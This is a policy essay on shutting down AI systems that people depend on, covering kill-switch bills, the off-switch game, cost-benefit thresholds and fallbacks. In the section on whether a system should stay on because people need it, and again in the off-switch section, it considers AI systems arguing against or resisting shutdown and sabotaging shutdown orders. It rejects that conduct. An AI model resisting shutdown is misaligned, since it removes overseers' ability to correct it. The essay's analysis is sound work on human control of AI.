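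An automatic stop avoids the hesitation seen in RAND's exercise, but a false alarm could cut off people who need the service. Suppose a monitor detects every real emergency and raises a false alarm on one safe day in a thousand. If an emergency occurs on one day in 10,000, the monitor will cause about ten mistaken stops for each justified one. A developer can easily accept that rate for a training run, but a hospital would need a fallback or an automatic response that disables only the risky functions.

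### What the law provides for

US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to remain able to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to do so.

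According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and that earn their company at least $500 million a year. Officials could order the company to restrict or shut down a system if its unintended behaviour caused at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage, or if it sabotaged an instruction to shut down. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first require the company to limit access or disable one ability. The company would carry out the order itself, since the bill doesn't give the government a way to shut systems down directly.

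The bill partly addresses continuity for users. It could require a developer to move services that depend on the affected AI to a backup system or an earlier version. The developer would also have to notify users where possible and preserve the model's parameters so that it could restore the service later. This could work well in cases like Anthropic's withdrawal of its newest models in June 2026, when customers still had older ones. It would work less well if the earlier version had the same flaw or the backup had too few chips to serve everyone. These duties apply to developers, so a hospital without trained staff would still be at risk if the backup failed.

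The fines may also be too small to outweigh the cost of stopping. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports a maximum fine of $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. A company that earned $500 million a year from a system would take in about $1.4 million a day, so it would lose far more by refusing than by stopping. But a company that earned $50 billion a year would take in about $137 million a day, roughly seven times the fine, and would need other reasons to obey, such as its reputation or the threat of further legal action.

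Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason that officials were more likely to misuse the power than to use it to stop a real emergency. He also feared that companies would do only what the law required and stop competing to be safer. The proportionality rule partly addresses the concern about misuse, but its protection would depend on how carefully officials compared the harm from the AI with the harm from stopping it.

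Senator John Kennedy proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let companies decide when to use it. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (A News, 2026) reports that he asked on 16 September to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block. Senator Rand Paul objected because AI would be used throughout the economy, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. His objection blocked the fast procedure but did not defeat the bill. The article describes no provision for keeping users' services running.

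Paul's example is a good argument against putting the same switch in every product, since an employee could press one by mistake or an attacker could misuse it. But widespread use also makes it more important to be able to stop one faulty system without stopping the rest. The bill's main weakness in this respect is that the company with the most revenue to lose would make the decision.

Britain's government has not proposed such a law. Its AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on the most advanced AI. A week later, a parliamentary committee called for comprehensive AI legislation. In the United States, Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it.

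### Should a system stay on because people need it?

If people came to depend on an AI system, its provider, its users or the system itself could argue that nobody should switch it off. The argument has three premises:

- Stopping the system would cause real harm.
- The harm would be greater than the risk of letting it run.
- Whoever compares the two is a reliable judge.

All three could be true. The ambulance manager would be right to leave the faulty system on while she trained dispatchers, but only for the nine weeks until they were ready. The argument can justify a delay but not keeping the system on permanently, and it gives people a reason to make stopping less harmful.

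The most serious problem with letting an AI system judge whether people can do without it is that its judgement may be unreliable. A system with a dangerous fault could make the same argument as a sound one, perhaps just as persuasively. Suppose one system in a hundred is faulty, and every system replies that people need it when threatened with shutdown. After hearing that reply, operators should still put the chance that their system is faulty at 1%. They need evidence that does not come from the system, such as another organisation's records or a trial in which staff do the work alone. Providers are not neutral judges either, because they lose revenue when a system stops.

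An AI system needs a stronger justification for resisting shutdown than for arguing against it. The system could warn its operators that switching it off would leave 400 homes without heating, and then obey their decision. Resistance would be justified only if the operators would still choose worse than the system after hearing the warning. If the system resisted and was wrong, people would also have lost the means of correcting its next mistake.

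This view is hardest to defend when an order is illegitimate. If a criminal stole a password and ordered a hospital's AI to stop, obedience could harm patients. But the hospital can guard against that by requiring two authorised people to confirm an order, with a separate procedure for emergencies. This protects patients without leaving the AI to decide which of its operators' instructions to follow.

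A staged handover removes much of the harm the argument relies on. In the ambulance example, it reduces deaths from 27 to nine. The city might save more lives by bringing back a few retired dispatchers for the districts where the AI made the most mistakes. But a staged handover exposes people to the system for longer, so it is unsuitable if the danger is growing quickly or the system is already attacking others. In those cases, operators can remove the most dangerous functions at once and hand over the rest in stages.

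### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, all then at the University of California, Berkeley, studied when a machine would have reason to let people switch it off. In their off-switch game, first published in 2016, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. The robot does not know U, but the person does. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Being switched off has a value of 0.

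If the robot acts without asking, its expected result is E[U], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. If it lets the person decide, a person who judges correctly will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. The expected result is then E[max(U, 0)], which can never be lower than either E[U] or 0:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The robot therefore never loses by leaving the person able to switch it off. It gains if it is unsure whether the action is good or harmful, because the person knows which.

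Suppose a system assigns a 90% probability to its work being worth 10 and a 10% probability to its work being worth −50. If it ignores the off switch, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If it lets someone who is always right decide whether to switch it off, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9, because that person stops it whenever its work is harmful.

This result depends on three main assumptions: the robot wants what the person wants, it is uncertain about the value of its action, and the person judges that value well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that the robot has less reason to defer to people who make mistakes, especially if it is confident. In the example, if the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, the expected result of deferring is 9 − 14e, which is better than 4 only if the person is wrong less than about 36% of the time.

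The original game does not include dependence, but we can add it by assuming that people need the service so much that switching it off is worth −30 instead of 0. Deferring to a person who makes mistakes is then worth 6 − 38e, which is better than 4 only if the person is wrong less than about 5% of the time. If switching it off were worth −60, even a perfect judge would never switch it off, because the worst result of leaving it on is −50. The switch would still work, but nobody would have a reason to use it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation entanglement.

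The calculation that seems to favour resisting people who make mistakes relies on the system's own estimate of how likely it is to be harmful. Suppose switching off is worth 0 again, and a fault makes the system 99% sure that its work is good when the true chance is 50%. By its own calculation, it should ignore anyone who is wrong more than about 5% of the time. If its operators are wrong 10% of the time, it will ignore them, and the true expected result will be −20, compared with 2 if it had deferred to them. Ryan Carey, another AI researcher, later made a similar objection, showing that a system may stop deferring to people if its programmers have made mistakes in its model of what people want.

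Reducing the harm caused by stopping the system is safer than letting the system decide whether its operators are competent. If the city in the earlier example had a fallback that raised the value of switching off from −30 to 0, its operators could be wrong up to 36% of the time, instead of 5%, before deferring to them did more harm than good.

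## How should a rare but severe loss be weighed?

A fallback costs money every year, but the loss it guards against may never come. Stopping a suspect AI system is a similar gamble, because the harm from stopping it is fairly certain and the danger may not be real. Economists usually weigh such choices by expected value, the probability-weighted average used in the off-switch game. This gives a threshold probability above which acting is worthwhile. The figures in the AI examples are invented and only illustrate the reasoning.

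### The threshold for a precaution

Suppose a country can keep a fallback ready for C dollars a year. Losing its AI systems would do damage worth L, and the fallback would prevent a share r of that damage. If the probability of the loss in any year is p, the fallback prevents p × r × L of damage a year on average. It is worth buying when that is more than C, which means when

p > C / (r × L)

Let C be $2 billion, r be 0.4 and L be $1,000 billion. The fallback would then save $400 billion if the loss happened, and the threshold is 2 ÷ 400, or 0.5% a year. At a probability of 1%, the fallback prevents $4 billion of damage a year on average, twice its cost. At 0.1% it prevents only $0.4 billion, so the country should spend the money on something else.

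Many precautions that pass this test will look wasteful. If the yearly probability is 0.5%, the country has a 61% chance of going a century without the loss, after spending $200 billion on a fallback it never used. The decision could still have been right, just as fire insurance can be worth buying for a house that never burns down. But a politician who faces an election within five years has a reason to save the $2 billion a year.

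### The threshold for stopping a system

Now suppose officials suspect that an AI system is dangerous. Stopping it would cost S, which includes any harm to people who rely on it. If the system is dangerous, stopping it would avoid damage worth D. Leaving it on costs p × D on average, where p is now the probability that it is dangerous. Officials should therefore stop it when

p > S / D

If S is $500 billion and D is $50 trillion, the threshold is 1%. A fallback that halves S to $250 billion lowers the threshold to 0.5%.

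Suppose investigators put the probability at 0.7%. Leaving the system on would then cost $350 billion on average. Without the fallback, officials should leave it on, because stopping it would cost $500 billion. With the fallback, they should stop it, which would save $100 billion on average. If the country faced such a decision once every 50 years, the fallback would be worth $2 billion a year for this purpose alone. Preparing for an accidental loss therefore makes a deliberate shutdown easier to justify, and a government that counts only accidental losses will spend too little on fallbacks.

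The threshold depends heavily on D. If a system's worst fault would cost $1,000 billion, the threshold would be 50%. It also rises if the stop might not work. For example, if copies are running elsewhere and a stop has only an even chance of preventing the damage, the 1% threshold becomes 2%.

Officials who follow the rule should expect most of the systems they stop to be harmless. If each system has a 1% chance of being dangerous, about 99 out of 100 will be harmless. The public may see this as a string of false alarms and demand that officials abandon the rule, even though it is working as intended.

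### Probabilities without a track record

Nobody can estimate the probability of losing all advanced AI by counting past cases, because it has never happened. People have used advanced AI widely for about four years. Even if the chance of a total loss were 50% a year, four years without one would still happen one time in 16. It would take about 600 years without a loss to show, with 95% confidence, that the risk was below 0.5% a year.

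Engineers often estimate the chance of a rare failure from the failure rates of individual parts, which fail often enough to be counted. Suppose a country runs its AI in two data centres, either of which could do all the essential work, and each has a 5% chance of being destroyed in a given year. If the two fail independently, the chance of losing both is 5% × 5%, or 0.25%. That is below the 0.5% threshold, so the fallback is not worth buying.

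But if a fifth of the failures come from a cause that destroys both centres, such as a flood in the valley where both stand, the chance of losing both is about 1.2%, and the fallback is worth more than twice its cost. Each centre is as reliable as before, so nobody could detect the problem from either centre's own record. A common-mode failure can make a spare nearly worthless, and the error from assuming independent failures grows with the number of spares.

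Forecasters can also break a disaster into steps. Suppose there is a 10% chance this year that a shared flaw stops every leading model, a 30% chance that the spare copies then fail too, and a 20% chance that people then cannot keep food and water moving. Multiplying the three gives 0.6%, just above the threshold. Each figure must assume that the earlier steps have happened. If a forecaster took the 20% figure from ordinary outages, when most other systems still work, the answer would be too low. It would also be too low if the forecaster missed another route to the disaster.

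The philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 10% risk that AI destroys humanity's long-term potential within a century. As Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, he multiplied a 50% chance of human-level AI by a 20% chance of disaster if it arrives.

Expert forecasts of unprecedented events can differ widely. Among the estimates of nuclear risk that Shulman and Thornley collected, one average of forecasts for a war between the United States and Russia is 0.38% a year, or about 32% over a century. Ord's estimate for a full-scale nuclear war is about 5% over a century, or roughly 0.05% a year. Different definitions explain part of the gap. Shulman and Thornley reply that estimates need not be accurate, because it is often enough that a risk exceeds some low value. Either figure would justify a precaution that is worth taking when the risk exceeds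 0.01% a year, but only the higher figure would justify one that requires a risk above 0.2%.

Averaging many forecasts helps less if they share the same errors. The economists Martin Weitzman and William Nordhaus disagreed about this for climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) used 22 studies of how much the Earth would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. From each study, he took the amount of warming that had only a 5% chance of being exceeded, and these amounts averaged 7 °C.

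Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that averaging the studies' margins of error would be correct only if they all used the same data. Combining independent studies should narrow the range. In his example, one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000, and averaging their margins of error gives a margin more than 15 times too wide.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) answered that most of the studies were different climate models, so their results could not simply be pooled like repeated measurements. He added that even a 2% chance of such warming would disturb him. Pooling the estimates of a panel of AI forecasters raises the same problem. If ten forecasters all relied on one report, their agreement is little better evidence than the report itself.

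### What governments should pay

In *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner argued that governments should apply cost-benefit analysis even to disasters whose probability nobody knows. One of his methods divides what a government spends on preventing a disaster by the damage the disaster would do, which gives roughly the probability that would justify the spending. Similarly, a government that refuses to pay $2 billion a year for the fallback is acting as if the risk were below 0.5%, and voters can ask it to justify that assumption.

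Shulman and Thornley applied cost-benefit analysis to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They considered a package of precautions, such as AI safety research and better detection of new diseases, that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They assumed the package would cut 0.1 percentage points from the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people.

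To compare money with deaths, they used what American agencies call the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation used $7 million as its lowest value for 2021 and $11.8 million as its main figure.

With 9 billion people in the world, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five in nine. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discounted this benefit by 7% a year, assuming that the government pays at the start and the benefit comes only after ten years. This left $646 billion, still well above the cost.

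The weakest figure is the 0.1-point cut in risk, which is based on an argument from plausibility, not a measurement. Under the threshold method, the package breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 points. A critic therefore has to argue that the cut would be smaller than that, which is easier to debate than its exact size.

Shulman and Thornley make a firmer case for the pandemic precautions on their list, because it relies on how often pandemics have happened rather than on a forecast of something unprecedented. One estimate put the cost of Covid to the United States at $16 trillion. If pandemics on that scale happen once a century, preventing a fifth of them would be worth up to $32 billion a year, and the measures would cost less. The case for an AI fallback is likewise stronger if it also helps during outages that last a few hours, because those are common enough for their frequency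 to be measured.

Their calculation counts only benefits to Americans and gives no weight to people who might never be born. Some philosophers argue that human extinction would be far worse than 8 billion deaths because it would also prevent the lives of all future people. Shulman and Thornley object that a government which accepted this argument would impose extreme costs on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would reject this. In the fallback example, making L a million times larger would lower the threshold from 0.5% a year to one in 200 million a year.

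### When the worst cases dominate

The rules for buying a precaution or stopping a system assume that L and D are finite and can be roughly estimated. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" shows that if damage has no known limit, the worst outcomes can dominate the calculation. As outcomes get worse, their probability falls and the harm they do rises, so the result depends on which changes faster.

In the simplified example in the table, harm grows tenfold each time people's income falls to a tenth of its previous level.

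| Share of income people keep | Harm | Probability falling 100-fold | Expected harm | Probability falling tenfold | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
| A hundredth | 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| A thousandth | 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |

If the probability falls 100-fold at each step, the total settles near 0.011 and the worst cases add little. If it falls only tenfold, every row adds another 0.01, so the total grows without limit. A distribution has a fat tail when the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly.

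Weitzman argued that ignorance itself produces fat tails. If outcomes follow a bell curve but people have to estimate its width from limited data, they must allow for the true curve being much wider than it appears. This makes extreme outcomes more likely in their forecast. In his model, as people get poorer, the value of an extra dollar rises faster than the probability of becoming that poor falls. Taken literally, his theorem means that people should pay almost any price to protect the future.

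Cutting off the calculation at some point makes the result finite, but the result then depends on where someone chose to stop. In the right-hand columns, stopping after three rows gives 0.03 and stopping after six gives 0.06. Weitzman accepted one way to avoid this problem, which is to have good reason beforehand to believe that the damage is limited, for example because it would affect only a small part of what a society owns.

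Losing advanced AI today probably qualifies for that exception, because working pumps, power stations and ordinary software would limit the damage. The damage from a dangerous AI system may have no such limit. Weitzman's short list of possible nightmare scenarios included "runaway computer systems", though he thought climate change more worrying. The theorem therefore affects D much more than L, and supports stopping a suspect system. In a society that had handed its essential work to AI, however, stopping the system might also cause losses with no clear limit. Comparing expected values would then give no answer, because both losses would be unlimited.

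Nordhaus thought Weitzman's theorem needed very strong assumptions. Weitzman's kind of model treats having no income as infinitely bad, so it implies that people should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however unlikely it is to hit the Earth, even if the chance is one in 10 to the power of a million. But real societies accept a tiny chance of ruin when preventing it would be extremely expensive.

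He also looked for fat tails in economic history, using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per person fell by more than half in about 1.1% of the 6,543 overlapping ten-year periods he examined. The worst case was Liberia, which lost 89% during its wars. Large falls were common, but their probability declined too quickly with size for the theorem to apply, unless people were more averse to risk than economists usually find.

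This evidence is weaker for a worldwide disaster, because the world could not import food and machinery as a single ruined country can. The evidence also shows only how large the falls were over 57 years, while Weitzman's argument concerns losses outside past experience.

Nordhaus objects that the theorem does not include policy, and this is his most useful point for decisions about AI. The very worst outcomes should not affect which measure people choose if no available measure could prevent them. For example, if a fallback could prevent 40% of a $1 trillion loss but would do nothing in a collapse of civilisation, a government should not count the value of civilisation as a benefit of buying it.

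He suggests repeating an analysis with rarer and rarer events to see whether the best choice keeps changing. His example is a rule for how far from an earthquake fault to build. If planning for a once-in-1,000-years earthquake gives almost the same distance as planning for a once-in-100-years one, the extreme events do not matter much. If the distance keeps growing with each rarer earthquake, no best policy exists.

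Weitzman and Nordhaus were closer to agreement by the end of their dispute. Weitzman said he cared more about the basic ideas than the mathematics he had chosen, and pointed out that slightly different assumptions about extreme damage changed Nordhaus's results a lot. Nordhaus (2011) concluded in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies. Quiggin (2017) found that most of the social cost of carbon emissions comes from unusually strong warming, even in an analysis without fat tails, unlimited losses or events with a probability of 1% or less. A severe loss can therefore dominate a decision about AI even if it is finite and not extraordinarily unlikely.

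### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

People who maximise expected value can also be exploited by anyone willing to make a big enough promise. In a dialogue called *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) describes an unarmed mugger who claims to have magical powers. Pascal thinks there is a 1-in-10-quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep his promise. The mugger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for a wallet worth one happy day. The expected gain is nearly 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

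Pascal's mistake may be to keep the probability fixed while the promise grows. Earlier in the dialogue he avoids it: he gives the mugger a 1-in-1,000 chance of repaying ten times the wallet's contents, but a much lower chance of repaying 2,000 times as much. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, a bigger promise does not raise the expected payoff. An AI provider could use the mugger's tactic by claiming that switching off its system might lead to the loss of trillions of future lives. Officials should ask what evidence supports the claim before they include trillions of lives in an expected-value calculation.

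We still need to decide what to do when a tiny probability is justified. Harris, in *Summary*, describes a £1,500 donation that could either buy mosquito nets and probably save a life, or support a project to create simulated brains that would live indefinitely. The project is probably physically impossible, but success would be so valuable that its expected value is higher than that of the nets. In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of enough value is better than a certain but modest gain.

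Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that avoiding fanaticism, the willingness to give up a sure benefit for a tiny chance of a vast one, can mean refusing trades that look good. Suppose someone is certain to save one life and can swap this for a 99% chance of saving ten. Each further swap again multiplies the number of lives by ten and the probability by 0.99, so every swap looks like a good deal. After 1,000 swaps, they have given up a certain rescue for about a 1-in-23,000 chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰⁰ people.

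Beckstead and Thomas find all three possible responses unpalatable. The first, recklessness, is to accept every swap. The second, timidity, is to refuse one at some point, which means giving up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The third is to accept that each swap is an improvement but deny that the last option is better than the first. This abandons transitivity, the principle that if one option is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

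*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson) argues that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it. Among other problems, people who reject it must either rank choices with the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability decide their rankings. Their rankings must also depend on remote events that their choices cannot affect, such as those in ancient Egypt. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) also argues that the intuitions against fanaticism are untenable in their fully general form.

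The blog essay *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) draws the opposite lesson from Beckstead and Thomas's paradox. It argues that people can set aside formal decision theory without being irrational when it gives bad results, as it may when values are huge. This fits how governments behave, but the essay does not say how large a value must be to count as huge.

Ignoring all probabilities below some cut-off is simpler, but the result depends on how people describe a risk. Suppose a government ignores anything with less than a 0.1% chance a year. It would plan for a 1% risk of losing AI, but it would ignore the same risk if it were listed as 20 separate causes, each with a 0.05% chance.

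These disputes need not worry someone deciding about a fallback with a threshold of 0.5%. That probability is 50 trillion times larger than the one Pascal gave the mugger, and people routinely insure against less likely losses. The disputes matter when L or D includes the whole future of humanity, because the threshold can then become so small that no evidence could show whether the risk is above or below it.

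### Other ways to decide

Several alternatives to expected value use probabilities differently or not at all. They are easiest to compare on the same two choices, whether to buy the $2 billion fallback and whether to stop a system when S is $500 billion and D is $50,000 billion.

**Minimax regret**, a rule the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, needs no probabilities. It selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice in the same circumstances. If a country buys the fallback and never loses its AI, its regret is $2 billion. If it doesn't buy the fallback and loses its AI, its regret is $398 billion, the $400 billion it could have saved minus the $2 billion cost. The rule therefore favours buying the fallback.

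Minimax regret would still favour the fallback at any price up to $200 billion a year, just as expected value would if the chance of a loss were 50%. It also requires stopping the suspect system, because the regret is $500 billion if people wrongly stop it and $49,500 billion if they wrongly leave it on. The same reasoning applies to every system that could conceivably do that much damage, even if the chance is one in a billion. The rule is useful when people know nothing about the probability, but it ignores any information they do have.

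**Risk-weighted utility**, from the philosopher Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013), keeps probabilities but lets people give extra weight to bad outcomes. One cautious version squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. If the chance of a loss is 0.25%, the chance of avoiding it is 99.75%, which squares to about 99.5%. The cautious person therefore treats a 0.25% risk as if it were 0.5%. This halves the threshold for the fallback to about 0.25% and the threshold for stopping the system to about 0.5%.

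Buchak's theory describes how cautious a person can rationally be, but does not cover how cautious a government should be on behalf of millions. Caution also does not always favour a shutdown. If a shutdown might cause a famine, a cautious person would give extra weight to that outcome too.

**Precautionary principles** range from weak to strong. A weak one only rules out using uncertainty as an excuse to ignore a serious risk, which expected value also rules out. A strong one forbids an action until somebody has shown that it is safe. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that strong versions are paralysing because every option carries risks. Officials who applied one consistently could neither leave a suspect AI system on, since nobody has shown that it is safe, nor switch it off, since nobody has shown that people can manage without it.

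For catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability, Sunstein did accept a narrower principle that people should pay particular attention to avoiding the worst case, while still considering the downsides of doing so. Weitzman reached a similar position by reasoning from expected value. He called his theorem a generalised precautionary principle for unlimited losses, but worried that it might stop all progress if people took it too literally.

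**Option value** is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that it matters when an action is irreversible, such as building on wild land. A developer who waits can still build later, after learning whether the land is worth more wild. A full expected-value calculation includes option value, but people miss it if they compare only "act now" with "never act".

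The earlier system, with a 0.7% chance of being dangerous, costs $350 billion on average if left on and $500 billion if stopped permanently. Suppose officials could instead pause it for a month at a cost of $40 billion, and an investigation during that month would establish for certain whether it was dangerous. They would then pay the $500 billion only if it was, which adds $3.5 billion on average. The total of $43.5 billion is far less than the cost of leaving the system on or stopping it permanently without investigating. The advantage would be smaller if the investigation could be wrong, and there would be none if it revealed nothing.

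A pause keeps options open only if people can undo it, which means the developer has to preserve the model's parameters and users have to be able to return to the system. Publishing a model's parameters is irreversible, and dismissing the last people who can do a job by hand is too, in practice. But money spent on a fallback also can't be recovered if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Weitzman noted the same dilemma with climate change, where greenhouse gases accumulate irreversibly but investment in clean technology may turn out to be partly unnecessary.

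| Rule | Buy the $2 billion fallback? | Stop the suspect system? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | If the risk is above 0.5% a year | If the risk is above 1% | Enormous losses can swamp everything else |
| Risk-weighted utility, with squaring | If the risk is above about 0.25% a year | If the risk is above about 0.5% | Someone has to choose how cautious to be |
| Minimax regret | Yes | Yes | Treats remote and likely dangers alike |
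| Strong precautionary principle | Yes, if the fallback is itself safe | Forbids both stopping it and leaving it on | Gives no answer when both choices are risky |
| Expected value with option value | Yes, unless waiting would reveal enough to justify the delay | Pause first, if a pause is cheap and informative | Depends on reversible choices |

The rules give the same answer on a cheap fallback when the risk is clearly above 0.5%. They differ most on whether to permanently stop a useful system because of a remote danger. At a risk of one in a million, expected value favours leaving the system on, because the average damage is only $50 million and stopping costs $500 billion, while minimax regret favours stopping it. Reducing S, the cost of stopping, makes this difference matter less. If a fallback cut S to $10 million, expected value would also favour stopping at that risk.

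## Which precautions are worth their cost?

For an essential service, the most useful precautions are a simpler way of working that needs no AI and regular drills to test it. A second AI provider helps in a short outage, and storing copies of a model costs very little, but neither keeps a service going when all advanced AI stops. Few organisations have tested a fallback for AI, so the best evidence comes from earlier technologies that people came to depend on.

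### Lessons from older technologies

Many computer programs once stored only the last two digits of a year, so programmers feared these programs would read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent years finding and correcting the dates. The research firm Gartner estimated the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

People still disagree about whether the repairs were necessary. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the money was wasted, because countries and small firms that had done little to prepare had few serious problems. He thought most organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke. Martyn Thomas, a computer scientist who worked on the repairs at the consultancy Deloitte, maintains that engineers removed many faults that would have caused serious failures. The countries that did little are also an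 imperfect comparison, because they benefited from software corrected elsewhere.

Both may be right, but about different systems. A shop could correct a wrongly dated invoice in January. In Sheffield, however, a date fault in a hospital laboratory's software went unnoticed until May, and 154 pregnant women received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Waiting for a failure is reasonable only if somebody will notice it quickly and can undo the harm. By that standard, an ambulance dispatch centre needs a fallback for its AI, while a marketing department can do without one.

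Satellite navigation is a closer parallel, because people depend on it in ways they rarely notice. Phone networks, power grids and banks use the time signal from GPS, the American system, to synchronise their equipment. A 2019 RTI International study, sponsored by a US government agency, estimated that losing GPS would cost the United States about $1 billion a day. In a 2023 study for the UK government, the consultancy London Economics estimated that losing satellite navigation for seven days would cost Britain £7.6 billion.

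One backup is eLoran, which sends strong radio signals from masts on the ground. The United States switched off its older Loran network in 2010 to save money. In November 2025 the UK government announced about £155 million for three things: eLoran, a network of accurate clocks, and equipment to detect jamming. If together they halved the loss from a seven-day outage, they would save £3.8 billion. The spending would then be worthwhile if the probability of such an outage during the equipment's lifetime were above about 4%, or somewhat higher with running costs included.

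A 2021 RAND study, however, found that an expensive new national backup for GPS was hard to justify by the losses it would prevent, because many users already had alternatives. Similarly, a fallback for AI is worth only what it adds to the substitutes people already have, so an office full of experienced clerks would gain little from a second AI provider.

Restoring a skill that has not quite died out can take little teaching, as the US Navy's experience shows. The Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation, the method of finding a ship's position from the stars, in about 2006. It started again in 2015 because officials worried about cyberattacks and reliance on GPS. Students got only about three hours of lessons. A navigator with a sextant can find a ship's position to within about 1.5 nautical miles, which is accurate enough for crossing an ocean but not for entering a narrow harbour.

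The Navy could do this because sextants, printed tables and teachers still existed. The US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for commercial ships, had never dropped the subject. If every school had dropped it for fifty years, three hours of lessons would not have been enough.

### Working without AI

A simpler mode does the essential part of a job by older means. At a waterworks where AI schedules the pumps, the simpler mode might be the old programmed controller, which would use more expensive electricity but still supply the town. Having such a mode protects against almost any loss of AI, including a deliberate shutdown. Operators in Ukraine have used manual control successfully after cyberattacks on their grid.

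In his RAND essay *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) recommends that infrastructure operators keep the ability to return to manual or older methods. He accepts that these may be less efficient and have "real costs to maintain", but gives no figures. The cost varies greatly. A waterworks that already owns the controller pays only for its upkeep, whereas an insurer that needs 70 extra claims handlers must pay their wages every year.

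Simpler modes fail when people cannot handle the volume of work, or when the old equipment has disappeared unnoticed. What the designers meant by "safe" also matters. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint advice from nine government agencies on AI in industrial equipment. It emphasises human decision-making and failsafe mechanisms, according to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*. But a failsafe that closes a valve may protect a water plant while leaving the town without water, whereas a fallback has to keep the water flowing.

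Software agents raise a similar problem. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from five countries advise organisations to make agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. They also recommend graceful degradation, where a system keeps doing part of its job when some functions fail. Both ideas are sensible, but referring cases works only if there are enough people to review them. An office with five reviewers could handle a few uncertain cases an hour, but not every case at once.

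In a drill, staff test whether a simpler mode works by turning the AI off for a planned period and doing the essential work without it. Someone stands ready to restore it if people are at risk. Suppose an office works 250 days a year, holds four drill days and gets 70% of its normal work done on each. It loses 1.2 days' output, or about 0.5% of its annual total. Drills can do more harm where mistakes are dangerous, so a hospital might start with one ward for one hour.

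A one-hour drill is enough to find tools with a hidden AI supplier, but a drill has to last several days before a backlog shows whether there are too few staff. A manager could test whether anyone could maintain AI-written code by asking programmers to make a small change to it without AI.

Technology companies already do something similar. Netflix built a program, Chaos Monkey, that shuts down some of the company's servers at random so that engineers have to design services that survive the loss. The six agencies recommend such "chaos testing" for AI agents. Drills can still give false comfort if staff know the date and prepare for it, or if managers always choose a quiet day. A few drills a year are also too little practice to keep staff from losing their skills, though they should reveal the loss.

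Larger stocks give people time to get a fallback working. Suppose a region uses $10 million of food a day. Five extra days' supply would tie up $50 million. If storage, interest and spoilage cost 10% of that a year, the region would pay $5 million a year, or about 0.14% of its spending on food. With deliveries by hand at 70% of normal, the extra stock would cover the shortfall for 17 days, as in the earlier example.

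Stocks help whatever causes a shortage, including a blackout or a strike. Businesses have learned that holding too little stock can cost more than it saves, and Jackson points to research from 2005 on how supply disruptions changed the case for just-in-time deliveries. But a stock cannot repair the system that normally refills it. Milk spoils, a city can store only a limited amount of electricity, and panic buying can empty a warehouse in a day.

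The broadest measure is to limit what organisations may hand to AI without a fallback. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Jackson cites a British proposal for "red lines" that would keep autonomous agents out of some infrastructure.

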